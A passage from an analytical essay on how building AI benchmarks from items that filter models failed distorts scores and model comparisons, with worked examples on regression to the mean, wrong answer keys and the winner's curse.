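A and B each solve 30 of the 80 remaining items, so both score 37.5% and the 2-point gap disappears. Removing 820 items that both models solved would alone have widened the gap. But F also solved 50 of the 60 items that A solved and B did not, and 30 of the 40 that B solved and A did not, so only ten of each kind remain.

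Guessing compresses scores further. If two models can only guess on the remaining items, both will get about a third of them right on a three-choice test, however far apart they were on the full pool. Selecting items that one model failed tends to inflate the gap between that filter model and other models, but it does not always inflate the gap between two other models. That depends on how many of the items that only one of the two got right are removed because the filter model also got them right.

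### A panel of five filter models

Benchmark builders can rely less on any one model by choosing items that several models failed. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) did this for a grammar test in 30 languages, which the language-services company RWS released in August 2026. A model reads one sentence and answers yes or no to whether it contains an error.

Three professional linguists per language wrote the sentences. Their web app tested each one on five filter models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1. A sentence qualified only if at least two of them missed an error in it or reported an error when it was correct. For example, three of the five accepted a Finnish sentence that used *Thaimaaseen* for "to Thailand" instead of the correct *Thaimaahan*.

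The other two linguists then reviewed each sentence without knowing which models it had fooled, and about 83% passed. This left roughly 110 to 140 candidates per language. Burkert and colleagues kept 100, half with errors and half without, giving priority to those that had fooled the most panel models.

They kept the strongest models off the panel so that the test would not be built around the weaknesses of the models likely to top the leaderboard. They required two failures so that no item would be selected because of one model's quirks.

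#### How the scores work

The main score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well yes-or-no answers match the truth. It uses four counts: errors the model flags (TP), correct sentences it accepts (TN), correct sentences it flags (FP) and errors it misses (FN).

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect model scores 1, guessing scores about 0, and a model that is always wrong scores −1. A model that flags 35 of 50 errors and accepts 35 of 50 correct sentences scores 0.4. When the set is balanced and the model does equally well on both kinds of sentence, as here, the coefficient is twice the accuracy minus one, so a difference of 0.1 corresponds to about 5 percentage points of accuracy.

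The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, averaged only 0.36 across the 30 languages. Three of the panel models did worse than guessing: Llama 4 Maverick scored −0.31, GPT-4o −0.24 and DeepSeek V3.1 −0.19. Gemini 3 Flash was also on the panel but scored 0.23 and came fifth among 82 model configurations, so being on a panel that needs only two failures doesn't force a model to the bottom of the ranking.

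#### Re-scoring without each family's vote

Burkert and colleagues checked whether the panel had put its own model families at a disadvantage. For Meta's family, they kept only the benchmark sentences that had fooled at least two of the four panel models from other companies, since these would have qualified without Llama 4 Maverick. They re-scored every configuration on this subset, then subtracted the average change for all other models from the average change for Meta's. They did the same for each of the other families on the panel.

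| Family | Panel model | Sentences kept, of 3,000 | Relative change in MCC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 2,196 | +0.11 | 0.09 to 0.13 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.1 | 2,198 | +0.07 | 0.06 to 0.08 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast | 2,299 | +0.07 | 0.06 to 0.08 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 2,405 | +0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 2,298 | −0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

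Three families gained noticeably when sentences were selected without using their own panel model. Grok 4.1 Fast is not on the leaderboard, so the whole xAI effect comes from Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3. Meta and DeepSeek still gained 0.12 and 0.06 after Burkert and colleagues left out the panel model itself. Bowman's second step therefore holds for some current families, but fails for OpenAI's models and barely holds for Google's. A possible reason for the OpenAI result is that GPT-4o is much older than most of the OpenAI models on the leaderboard and may not share many of their mistakes.

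A change of 0.07 matters in the crowded middle of this leaderboard. If Grok 4.3 rose by that much from its score of −0.07, it would pass about a dozen other configurations. The same change would matter less near the top, where Grok 4.20 is the only model from these three families. If Grok 4.20 rose from 0.20 to 0.27, it would pass only one configuration, Gemini 3 Flash.

This design is strong because it compares the same models on two sets of items, so differences in overall ability largely cancel. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) checked for a similar bias in *JMedEthicBench*, a Japanese medical-safety test, by comparing model families that had helped to filter the items with three outside models. Their filter kept requests that at least two models had correctly refused, so any bias should have favoured the filter families. But a family may score well because of the filter or because it is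 safer, and comparing different models on the same filtered items can't separate the two. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out remaining effects of the filter.

#### What the re-scoring leaves untested

Removing one family's vote leaves the other four in place, so every subset is still selected by failure. The subset for Google, for example, consists of sentences that fooled at least two of GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1. The check estimates how much each family loses through its own panel model. It can't show what the gap between Google's and Meta's models would be on all the sentences the linguists tried, including those that fooled none of the panel models, or how much Anthropic's models gained from having no Anthropic model on the panel.

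The excluded family also still influences which items remain. Burkert and colleagues gave priority to sentences that had fooled more panel models. They included 62% of the valid candidates that fooled two models and 81% of those that fooled three. A sentence that fooled Grok and DeepSeek was more likely to be included if it also fooled Llama, and it stays in the subset meant to exclude Llama's influence. The re-scoring therefore probably understates the disadvantage. Burkert and colleagues note that they only narrowed the finished benchmark and did not repeat the selection on all candidates.

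### Filtering against one model and testing others

Benchmark builders sometimes have a good reason to choose items that a particular model fails. If a model can pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question from the options alone, the item may measure something other than the intended skill. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried to remove such items from 11,990 published four-option questions for Ukrainian judges.

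Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four options, eight times per item in random order. Haiku picked the right one 38.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. He dropped items that Haiku got right at least five times out of eight, and a few with too many unreadable replies. This left 8,128 items, or 67.8% of the bank.

All three models were tested with the question hidden, on the items that passed the filter. Haiku scored 20.4%, which is worse than guessing, so by that measure the filter had worked. But GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32.0%.

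Some of a model's score can come from a habit of choosing one letter. Llama 3.1 8B answered A 92% of the time and scored 29.2%, mostly because A was correct on 29% of the kept items. Ovcharov calculated what each model would earn from its letter habits alone and subtracted this from its score. The excess was 26.5 points for GPT-5.6, 8.1 for Sonnet 4.6 and at most 1.5 for the other ten models in his first test. In November 2026 he added five more models and found large excesses for two, Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.0 points) and GPT-5.4 (10.5). The questions had been public since July 2024, so he also tested whether the models had memorised them, and found no sign that this explained the results.

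#### Kept and rejected items

The rejected items were easier for almost every model to guess. Eleven of the twelve outside models in the first group scored between 51.8% and 78.9% on them with the question hidden. Haiku's correct guesses were therefore a useful sign of which items had give-away options, though its failures were much weaker evidence that an item had none.

Ovcharov reports scores for both groups, so we can see how the filter changed the gaps between models. Weighting each group's scores by its share of the bank gives a rough estimate for all the items.

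| Comparison | Kept items | Rejected items | Whole bank (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 over Haiku 4.5, question hidden | +31.1 | −1.1 | +21 |
| GPT-5.6 over Haiku 4.5, question shown | +38.3 | +15.5 | +31 |
| GPT-5.6 over Sonnet 4.6, question hidden | +19.5 | +5.9 | +15 |
| GPT-5.6 over Sonnet 4.6, question shown | +21.8 | +5.5 | +17 |
| DeepSeek R1 over Ministral 8B, question hidden | +1.8 | +12.5 | +5 |

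The filter widened GPT-5.6's lead over Haiku by about 10 points with the question hidden and 7 with it shown. GPT-5.6's lead over Sonnet, which was not used for filtering, grew by about 5 points in both conditions. With the question hidden, the gap between DeepSeek R1 and Ministral 8B shrank because the filter had removed most of the items that either could guess. These figures are estimates, since the scores on rejected items come from a sample of 200, but they show gaps both widening and narrowing within a single bank.

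Ovcharov selected items by how Haiku did without the question, but the gaps also widened on the ordinary exam, where the question is shown, because selecting on one outcome affects any related outcome.

#### Sharing the filter model's preferences

On most of the kept items, the option Haiku tends to choose is wrong, so a model that tends to choose the same options will make the same mistakes. Two models choosing independently would agree about 25% of the time, but ten of the twelve outside models agreed with Haiku's choice on 42% to 53% of items, while GPT-5.6 agreed on only 35%.

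Models that agreed more with Haiku also tended to lose more accuracy between the rejected and kept items. The correlation was 0.89, but it depended heavily on Llama 3.1 8B, which made almost no use of the options. Without that model, the correlation across the other eleven was 0.58, which is suggestive at best.

Sonnet comes from the same company as Haiku but agreed with it less often than nine of the other eleven models did. Whether two models are related therefore doesn't reliably predict whether they make the same mistakes, and a benchmark builder can't make a filter neutral just by leaving models related to the filter model off the leaderboard.

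Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting that fewer items will remain. The M-GATE results suggest that this spreads the disadvantage over more model families without removing it. His own result comes from one question bank and one filter model, so it doesn't prove that every such filter will fail against a stronger model.

### Absolute scores and the human case

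A simple example confirms Bowman's fourth step. If a lawyer gets 98% on an exam of 1,000 questions and a benchmark builder keeps only the 20 she missed, she will score zero on those, and that score won't measure how well she knows the law.

His fifth step extends this to everyone else's scores, but that extension needs a qualification. A's score of 50% on B's failures does measure how A performs on items that B fails, though not how A performs in general. A has solved 60 of those 120 items, and its results on the other 880 in the pool are unknown, so its accuracy on the whole pool could be anywhere from 6% to 94%.

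Bowman warns that low scores on items chosen because a particular model failed them encourage "underclaiming", meaning unjustified statements that AI systems can't do something. He argues that underclaiming makes researchers less credible and leaves people less prepared for systems that work well.

M-GATE shows that the difference can be large. Burkert and colleagues tested five configurations on 541 valid sentences they had left out of the benchmark, each of which at most one panel model had got wrong.

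| Configuration | MCC on the easier sentences | MCC on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5 High | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | −0.16 |

GPT-5.4 recognises grammatical errors fairly well on the easier sentences, though a reader who saw only the benchmark might conclude that it can't. The gaps between models also differ between the two sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads GPT-5.4 by 0.52 on the benchmark and by 0.26 on the easier set. Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 High by 0.18 on the benchmark but trails it by 0.01 on the easier set.

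Burkert and colleagues chose the 541 sentences from those that at least four of the five panel models had judged correctly. They describe the set as having no adversarial selection, which goes too far, because this is still selection on the outcome, only in the other direction. It probably makes the models look better than they would on all the candidates. The linguists' full set of attempts would most likely give scores and gaps between those in the two columns.

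### Where a model's failures are useful

Bowman objects to using these sets as benchmarks, but he thinks the same method is promising for training data, analysing how models behave and comparing the robustness of a known set of models.

Training examples can be useful even if they are unrepresentative and exaggerate a model's weaknesses. Nie and colleagues added the training examples from all three of their rounds to RoBERTa's other training data. Its accuracy on the round 3 test rose from 22.4% to 44.4%, and its accuracy on MNLI hardly changed (90.6% before, 91.0% after).

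For analysis, the content of the failures matters more than the score. The Finnish sentence about Thailand shows a rule that several models don't apply, and a developer can look for more cases like it. A test builder can also use failures to decide what a new test should cover, then collect ordinary examples of those things without consulting any model. Bowman recommends this, and thinks a small, carefully checked test set is better than a large one built from failures.

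A benchmark builder can compare a known set of models by using each one in turn as the filter and counting its failures. In the pool of 1,000, A fails 100 items and B fails 120, which reveals the 2-point gap that the scores on the failures had hidden. Bowman and Dahl propose occasional competitions along these lines, which would compare how hard it is to find valid examples that each system gets wrong.

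Nie and colleagues recorded figures of this kind while building their dataset. In round 1, 18.3% of the statements workers wrote fooled BERT and passed the human check, compared with 8.1% for RoBERTa in round 2. This suggests that RoBERTa was harder to fool, which agrees with the MNLI results but not with the scores on the round 2 test set. The comparison is imperfect because the passages differed and workers had more attempts per passage in round 2. A fair comparison would give every model the same passages and number of attempts.

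## Failures caused by chance or by wrong answer keys

A model can fail an item it is able to solve. Language models often answer the same question differently on different tries, so some failures happen by chance. Other failures are recorded when the model is right and the answer key, the list of reference answers used for marking, is wrong. Builders who select the items a model failed will collect both kinds, along with questions the model can't answer.

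### Running the same model twice

Suppose a model always solves 800 of the 1,000 items in a pool and solves each of the other 200 half the time. Its accuracy is 90%. In a single run it fails about 100 items, all from the 200. If a benchmark builder keeps only those 100 items and runs the same model on them again, the model will solve about 50.

This is regression toward the mean, in which results chosen for being extreme tend to be less extreme when measured again. Francis Galton described it in the 1880s, after finding that the children of very tall parents tend to be tall, but less tall than their parents. Here the builder has picked the uncertain items on which the model happened to be unlucky, and there is no reason to expect that bad luck to repeat.

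This can badly distort a comparison with a successor. If the builder records the old model's score as 0% and then tests a new model of the same ability, the new model scores 50% and seems to have gained 50 points.

In general, if the model solves item i with probability pᵢ, the builder keeps that item with probability 1 − pᵢ, and the expected score on a second run is

second-run score = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σ (1 − pᵢ)

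In the example this is 50/100. Items that the model always or never solves add nothing to the numerator, so the second-run score is zero only if the model's results never vary.

Suppose the new model is slightly better and solves the 200 uncertain items 60% of the time. Its accuracy on the pool is 92%, a gap of 2 points. On the old model's 100 failures it scores 60%, an apparent gain of 60 points over the old model's recorded zero. If the builder runs the old model on those items again, it scores 50% and the gap falls to 10 points. This second run removes the part of the gap that comes from chance, but the remaining gap is still five times the gap in the pool because the builder has dropped the 800 items that both models always solve.

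### One unlucky model or several

The share of failures that come from chance depends on how many models have to fail. Suppose four models with the same abilities attempt a pool of 1,000 items. Each always solves 700 items, solves another 200 half the time and never solves the last 100, and the models' luck on the 200 uncertain items is independent.

| Rule for keeping an item | Uncertain items kept | Unsolvable items kept | Each model's score on a new run |
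|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen model fails it | 100 | 100 | 25% |
| All four models fail it | 12.5 | 100 | 5.6% |
| At least one of the four fails it | 187.5 | 100 | 32.6% |

The fractions are averages. Selecting only items that every model fails removes most failures caused by chance, while selecting items that at least one model fails keeps nearly all of them. Two well-known benchmarks with similar names use selection rules close to these two extremes.

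### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, with 2,500 academic questions written by nearly 1,000 experts. Contributors tried each question on several leading models before submitting it. A question with an exact answer went forward only if the models couldn't solve it. A multiple-choice question went forward if the models did worse on average than random guessing, so it could pass even if one of them got it right.

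The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Expert reviewers then cut these to 6,000 candidates, and finally to 2,500 public questions and a private set, according to the *Nature* version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium.

The organisers also encouraged contributors to adjust a question when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, for instance by adding answer choices. This makes lucky guesses less likely, but each new try also gives the models another chance to fail by bad luck. If four models each solve a question half the time, they all fail it together on about 6% of tries. Over five tries, the chance of this happening at least once is about 28%.

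The models available at release scored low, but not zero.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6% |
| o1 | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text-only questions) | 8.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort (text-only questions) | 13.4% |

Phan and colleagues write that the low scores are partly by design, and they attribute scores above zero to noise, since a model sometimes guesses right on a question it had failed before. They chose to leave these questions in rather than run the models again and remove them. They also warn that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress".

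About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, with five or more options. A program that picked options at random and got every other question wrong could score up to 4.8%, which is more than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro. The filter tends to push the models used for filtering below the guessing rate, so a new model could gain a point or two just by guessing without sharing their preferences for certain answers.

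Scores have risen substantially since then. In January 2026 Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 38.3%, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026). By late 2026 the top score on Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, was 54.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was fourth with 46.1%.

Regression toward the mean can't explain most of the rise from 8% to 55%, because the models of the time were tested again at release and most scored below 10%. The obvious explanation is that models improved, though the questions have been public since 2025 and some may have entered training data. But the rise is on questions that earlier models failed, so it doesn't measure progress on academic questions in general. By the time of release, leading models were already scoring over 90% on MMLU, an older test that also covers many academic subjects.

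### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) took almost the opposite approach in *Humanity's First Exam*. They used easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, to measure how reliably models do things that people find simple.

They began with widely shared social-media posts about elementary mistakes by AI models, expanded these into 500 trial prompts and sorted the skills involved into 23 categories. They then wrote new questions, called seeds, for each category. Five models answered each seed four times: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A seed qualified only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong, the question was easy to explain and easy for people to solve, and a failure on it looked absurd.

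Requiring at least one error in 20 answers is very lenient. If all five models have the same probability p of solving a question on each try, and the tries are independent, the question qualifies with probability 1 − p²⁰.

| Chance of solving the question on one try | Chance that it qualifies |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 95% | 64% |
| 90% | 88% |
| 50% | over 99.9% |

The rule removes questions that all five models almost always solve and keeps nearly all the others. A qualifying seed may be one that a model can't solve, or one that a generally reliable model got wrong once.

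The requirements were met by 321 seeds. The finished benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related prompts, each built from a seed, and covers 20 of the 23 categories. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, although the benchmark was built from failures. Regression toward the mean partly explains these high scores. Some seeds also qualified because a weaker panel model failed them, and some of the 18 models may be better than any on the panel, which Kelly and colleagues used in May and June 2026.

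Kelly and colleagues care more about consistency, so they also counted how often a model was right every time across repeated runs and the variants in a family. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. At least one of the 18 scored as low as 18.6%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

Repeated runs handle the problem of chance well because they measure how often a model fails instead of treating one failure as an inability. But the filter still affects which questions the results describe. An easy question that the panel solves 99.9% of the time had only a 2% chance of entering the test, and there may be a great many such questions in ordinary use. Models are therefore probably more reliable on easy questions in general than on those in the test. The categories also came from known failures, so even new questions written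 for them come from areas where models had already gone wrong.

The filter could also put the panel models at a disadvantage that fresh runs wouldn't remove. Suppose five panel models and one outsider are tested on 1,000 easy questions. Each model has 20 weak questions, which it solves only half the time, and it always solves the rest, so all six have an accuracy of 99%. No two models share a weak question. A panel model's weak question qualifies for the test 94% of the time, while the outsider's never do, because the panel models always solve them. The test then contains about 94 questions, on which each panel model scores 90% and the outsider scores 100%.

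Real models share many weaknesses, which would make this penalty smaller. On single tries, the best five models all scored at least 96%, so a panel model among them can have lost at most 4 points. The penalty could be larger on the consistency measure and for models lower in the ranking. But a low score for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for example, would not be evidence of a penalty, because it is a small model that would probably trail the leaders anyway. A fair check would compare each panel model with models outside the panel that do equally well on unfiltered tests.

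### Tests built from errors that users flagged

A developer can also let users find the failures. When someone reports a factual error in a model's answer, the developer saves the prompt and later uses it to compare the next model with the old one. The prompts come from actual use and the errors mattered enough for someone to report them, but the set still depends on what the old model got wrong.

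Suppose the old model answers 10,000 prompts. It always makes an error on 200 of them and has a 50% chance of making one on another 600, so about 500 of its answers, or 5%, contain errors. Users flag all of these answers. The new model also makes errors on 5% of prompts. It has the same error rate as the old model on half of the prompts in each group, and makes the rest of its errors on other prompts.

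| | Error rate on all 10,000 prompts | Error rate on the 500 flagged prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, original answers | 5% | 100% |
| Old model, new answers | 5% | 70% |
| New model | 5% | 35% |

If the developer compares the new model's answers with the original ones, errors seem to fall by 65%. Running the old model again makes the comparison fairer, but errors still seem to fall by half. The developer could truthfully announce at launch that the new model makes half as many errors on prompts where users had flagged mistakes, even though users would see as many errors as before.

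This happens because the set includes the old model's weak spots but not the new model's. The comparison does show whether the new model repeats known errors, which a developer needs to check before replacing the old one. A broader claim about accuracy would require prompts chosen without regard to either model's answers. Adding prompts on which users had flagged the new model would make the comparison more even, but subtle mistakes would still be rare in the set because users report only the errors they notice.

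If the users were complaining about a third, older model, the test items were not selected for chance failures by either of the two models being compared. The one that shares more of the older model's mistakes is still at a disadvantage.

### How failures collect wrong answer keys

A model that fails an item by chance will usually pass if it tries again, but if the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer will fail every time.

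Suppose 20 of 1,000 items, or 2%, have wrong answer keys, and a model solves 95% of the other 980. It fails 49 of those 980, and it is also marked wrong on all 20 miskeyed items if none of its answers happens to match a wrong key. Wrong keys then account for 20 of its 69 apparent failures, or 29%. This share is larger for better models.

| Accuracy on sound items | Real failures | Share of apparent failures due to wrong keys |
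|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98 | 17% |
| 95% | 49 | 29% |
| 98% | 20 | 51% |
| 99% | 10 | 67% |

Requiring several models to fail makes this worse. If a second model also solves 95% of sound items and its errors are independent, it fails only two or three of the 49 sound items that the first one failed. It also fails all 20 items with wrong keys. Keeping only the items that both models failed leaves about 22, nearly 90% of which have wrong keys. Real models share many errors, so the actual proportion would be lower, but requiring more models to fail still raises it, because this removes items failed by chance and keeps those with wrong keys.

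In Humanity's Last Exam, about 13,000 of 70,000 attempted questions passed the model-failure filter and went to reviewers. If 2% of the attempted questions had wrong answer keys and all of those passed, they would make up about 11% of the questions sent to reviewers. The reviewers would have to catch about four-fifths of them to bring the rate back to 2%.

#### Evidence from annotator agreement

The experiments with AFLite, the algorithm that drops items simple classifiers can solve, offer indirect evidence on this. Five crowd workers had labelled each test item in MNLI and SNLI, and the majority label became the key. Phang and colleagues found that the workers agreed less on the items that survived filtering when the filter model was stronger. Agreement on the items dropped in the first round was high whichever model they used.

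Low agreement doesn't prove that an answer key is wrong. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the remaining items were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. They point out that ambiguous items aren't suited to marking against a single majority label, but can still be useful if builders collect more labels and ask models to predict the distribution of people's answers. Combining several filter models wouldn't help, since the pattern was the same for all of them.

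#### Evidence from re-marked benchmarks

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence. They inspected samples of questions from 15 older benchmarks on which leading models already did well, corrected wrong answer keys, and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One contradictory GSM8K problem begins with ten stalls of cows and later refers to "the twenty stalls".

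They then compared the average number of errors per model before and after the cleaning.

| Benchmark | Errors before | Errors after | Share caused by faulty questions or keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (school mathematics) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| TabFact (reading tables) | 17.3 | 4.3 | 75% |
| HotpotQA (reading) | 26.4 | 2.3 | 91% |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 20.5 | 19.5 | 5% |

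The share was above half on eight of the 14 benchmarks they analysed in this way. For SVAMP, 30 of the 300 sampled questions were faulty, and those 30 caused about three-quarters of the apparent failures. The average model failed only about half of the faulty questions. A model can pass an ambiguous question by reading it the same way as the person who wrote it.

The low figure for MMLU high-school mathematics means that nearly all the failures on that test were real, so a builder can't assume that the remaining errors on an old benchmark are just noise. Even after the benchmarks were cleaned, almost every model made some mistakes on almost every one of them.

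#### Evidence from physics questions

For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a study of how well AI models check reasoning, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) needed physics problems with reliable answers. They closely examined the 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam that were text-only, had an exact answer and required several steps of reasoning. In 16 of them, the reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible.

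Other questions have more than one defensible answer. One question about metal fatigue requires assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key uses ten million, but one million is equally standard, so a model that uses one million is unfairly marked wrong.

Yeadon and colleagues kept 79 questions for their main study and corrected the answers to 14 of them. A physicist who solved all 79 correctly would have scored about 82% with the original keys. The error rate may differ in the rest of the exam, because physics makes up about 9% of it and long calculations with exact answers may be unusually easy to get wrong. Such questions are also likely to pass a filter based on model failures when their keys are wrong.

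The exam's organisers removed errors that the public reported in early 2025, and in September 2026 they released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a continually revised copy of the exam. Scale Labs describes it as a way for researchers to move on once models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original, the score above which most remaining failures are caused by faulty questions. The organisers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones they had held back. If they identified the easy questions by how well models did on them, they were again selecting questions by the outcome that the exam measures.

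### Wrong keys and the gap between two models

Wrong keys lower the scores of good models and can also change the gap between two models. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite distorted comparisons between models as a reason for repairing the exam in *HLE-Verified*, another revised version.

The effect is easiest to see with yes-or-no questions, where a wrong key moves the mark from the model that answered correctly to the one that answered incorrectly. In the earlier example, A really solves 60 of the 100 discordant items and B solves 40. If the keys are wrong for a fifth of the items each model solves, A keeps 48 of its marks and gains 8 of B's, for a total of 56, and B ends up with 44. The gap falls from 20 points to 12.

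If e is the share of wrong keys, and they are as common on the items A solved as on those B solved, then

measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

With 2% wrong keys the loss is trivial, but wrong keys may be much more common on discordant items than in the whole pool. Vendrow and colleagues expected models to disagree on badly written questions, and used disagreement as one sign of a faulty question. A builder who keeps only questions on which models disagree could therefore collect many with doubtful keys, and the gap on them would understate how much better A is at answering them.

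When answers are open-ended, B's mistake will seldom match the mistake in the key, so both models are marked wrong. The item then drops out of a disagreement set, where the gap hardly changes, but it stays in a set of items that at least one model failed and shrinks the gap there. In the pool of 1,000, such a set had 160 items and a gap of 12.5 points. If 2% of all keys are wrong, about 17 items that both models solved will join the set as apparent failures, and two items that only one model solved will become shared failures. The gap then falls to about 11.1 points.

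Wrong keys can also widen a gap. If the builder used a model to draft the answers, and A tends to make the same mistakes as that model, some of A's wrong answers will be scored as correct and its measured lead over B will grow.

### Re-checking only the items that models fail

Benchmark builders who suspect wrong answer keys usually start with the items that models failed, because most of the detectable errors are there. This saves much work, but it again selects items by model results, and the corrections can favour some models over others.

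In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) gave 15 models 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams. They checked the answer key by hand only for questions where at most one model's answer matched the key. They found and corrected two errors in the key, both on a 25-question high-school exam. A model that had given both right answers gained 8 percentage points on that exam.

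If just two of the 15 models had made the same mistake as the key, nobody would have re-checked the question. Those two would have kept their undeserved marks, and the models that answered correctly would have been marked wrong. The procedure therefore finds a wrong key only when almost no model makes the same error. Vendrow and colleagues applied a broader rule and inspected every question that at least one model failed. They still describe their count of faulty questions as a lower bound, since all the models could have given the same wrong answer as the key.

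Medical researchers call this problem discrepant analysis. In the 1990s they compared new genetic tests for chlamydia with the older method of growing the bacteria in a laboratory, which misses many infections. They accepted the result when the two tests agreed, and used a third test only to decide which was right when they disagreed.

Suppose 100 people are infected. The new test detects 90, and the old test also misses eight of the remaining ten. Both tests call these eight healthy, so no one re-tests them. Even if the third test is perfect, researchers find only 92 infections. They conclude that the new test detects 90 out of 92, or 98%, when the true figure is 90%. Re-testing can turn an apparent error by the new test into a success, but not the reverse.

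The same thing happens if a developer re-checks only the questions its own model failed. In an example with 1,000 yes-or-no questions, 100 have wrong keys, and two models each give the true answer 80% of the time, with independent errors.

1. On the 900 sound questions, each model gets 720 right.
2. On the 100 with wrong keys, model A gives the true answer to 80. The original key marks these as failures, so the developer re-checks them, corrects the keys and gives A the marks.
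3. A gives the false answer to the other 20. These match the key, so the developer never looks at them, and A keeps those marks too. Its total is 820.
4. The developer marks model B with the partly corrected key. B gets 64 of the 80 corrected questions right. On the 20 uncorrected ones it gets credit only for its four false answers. Its total is 788.

Model A leads by 3.2 points, although the models are equally good. If the developer re-checked every question, both would score 800. Re-checking both models' failures would treat them equally but would miss the wrong keys that both models had matched. The developer could estimate how many of these errors remain by re-checking a random sample of the questions that both models apparently passed.

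### The winner's curse

Choosing the top model on a leaderboard raises a related problem. When many models take the same test, luck usually accounts for part of the highest score. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

Suppose ten equally good models would each solve 80% of a very large set of tasks. On a random sample of 500 tasks, each model's score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If their results were independent, the highest of the ten scores would average about 82.8%. In practice, models tend to solve the same tasks, so the highest score would average closer to 80%.

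Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much chance inflates the top score on real leaderboards. One of these was SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software-engineering tasks with results for 173 models. They repeatedly drew about 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and measured how far the score of each draw's top model exceeded that model's score on all 500 tasks. They averaged this excess and scaled it down to allow for the smaller draws, which gave an estimate of 0.9 points. This correction lowers the score of the two models tied for first place from 79.2% to 78.3%.

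The top score on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Xu and colleagues also tested the method by ranking models on half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half. The average error in the winner's score fell from 2.38 points to 0.73.

The winner's curse affects even an unfiltered benchmark. Unlike the bias from filtering, it shrinks as the sample grows, and four times as many tasks would roughly halve it. Filtering can worsen it by leaving fewer tasks. Cutting the accounting test from 599 tasks to 160 would nearly double it, if scores varied as much from task to task in both sets.

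## Choosing hard or discriminating items from pooled results

Builders with results from many models can estimate how hard each item is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones, then keep the items that suit their purpose. Many use item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate item difficulty and test-taker ability together. Test designers developed it for human exams, and AI researchers now apply it by treating each AI model as a test-taker.

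### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, give the standard two-parameter formula for the probability P that a model solves an item:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is the item's discrimination. Ability and difficulty share one scale, so a model has an even chance of solving an item whose difficulty equals its ability. Discrimination is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability around that point. Researchers estimate all three by finding the values that best fit a table of which models solved which items.

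For example, *CWE-bench* (2026), a software-security test for AI agents, fitted a simpler version in which every item has the same discrimination. Of the 250 tasks, 66 had a difficulty above the strongest agent's ability, so even that agent should solve each of them less than half the time. The agents ranked the same by ability as by average score, but the method added a common scale for agents and tasks.

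Suppose model A has an ability of 2, model B has an ability of 1, and every item has a discrimination of 1.

| Item difficulty | A | B | Gap (points) | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98.2% | 95.3% | 2.9 | 1 |
| 0 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 15.0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 24.5 | 1 |
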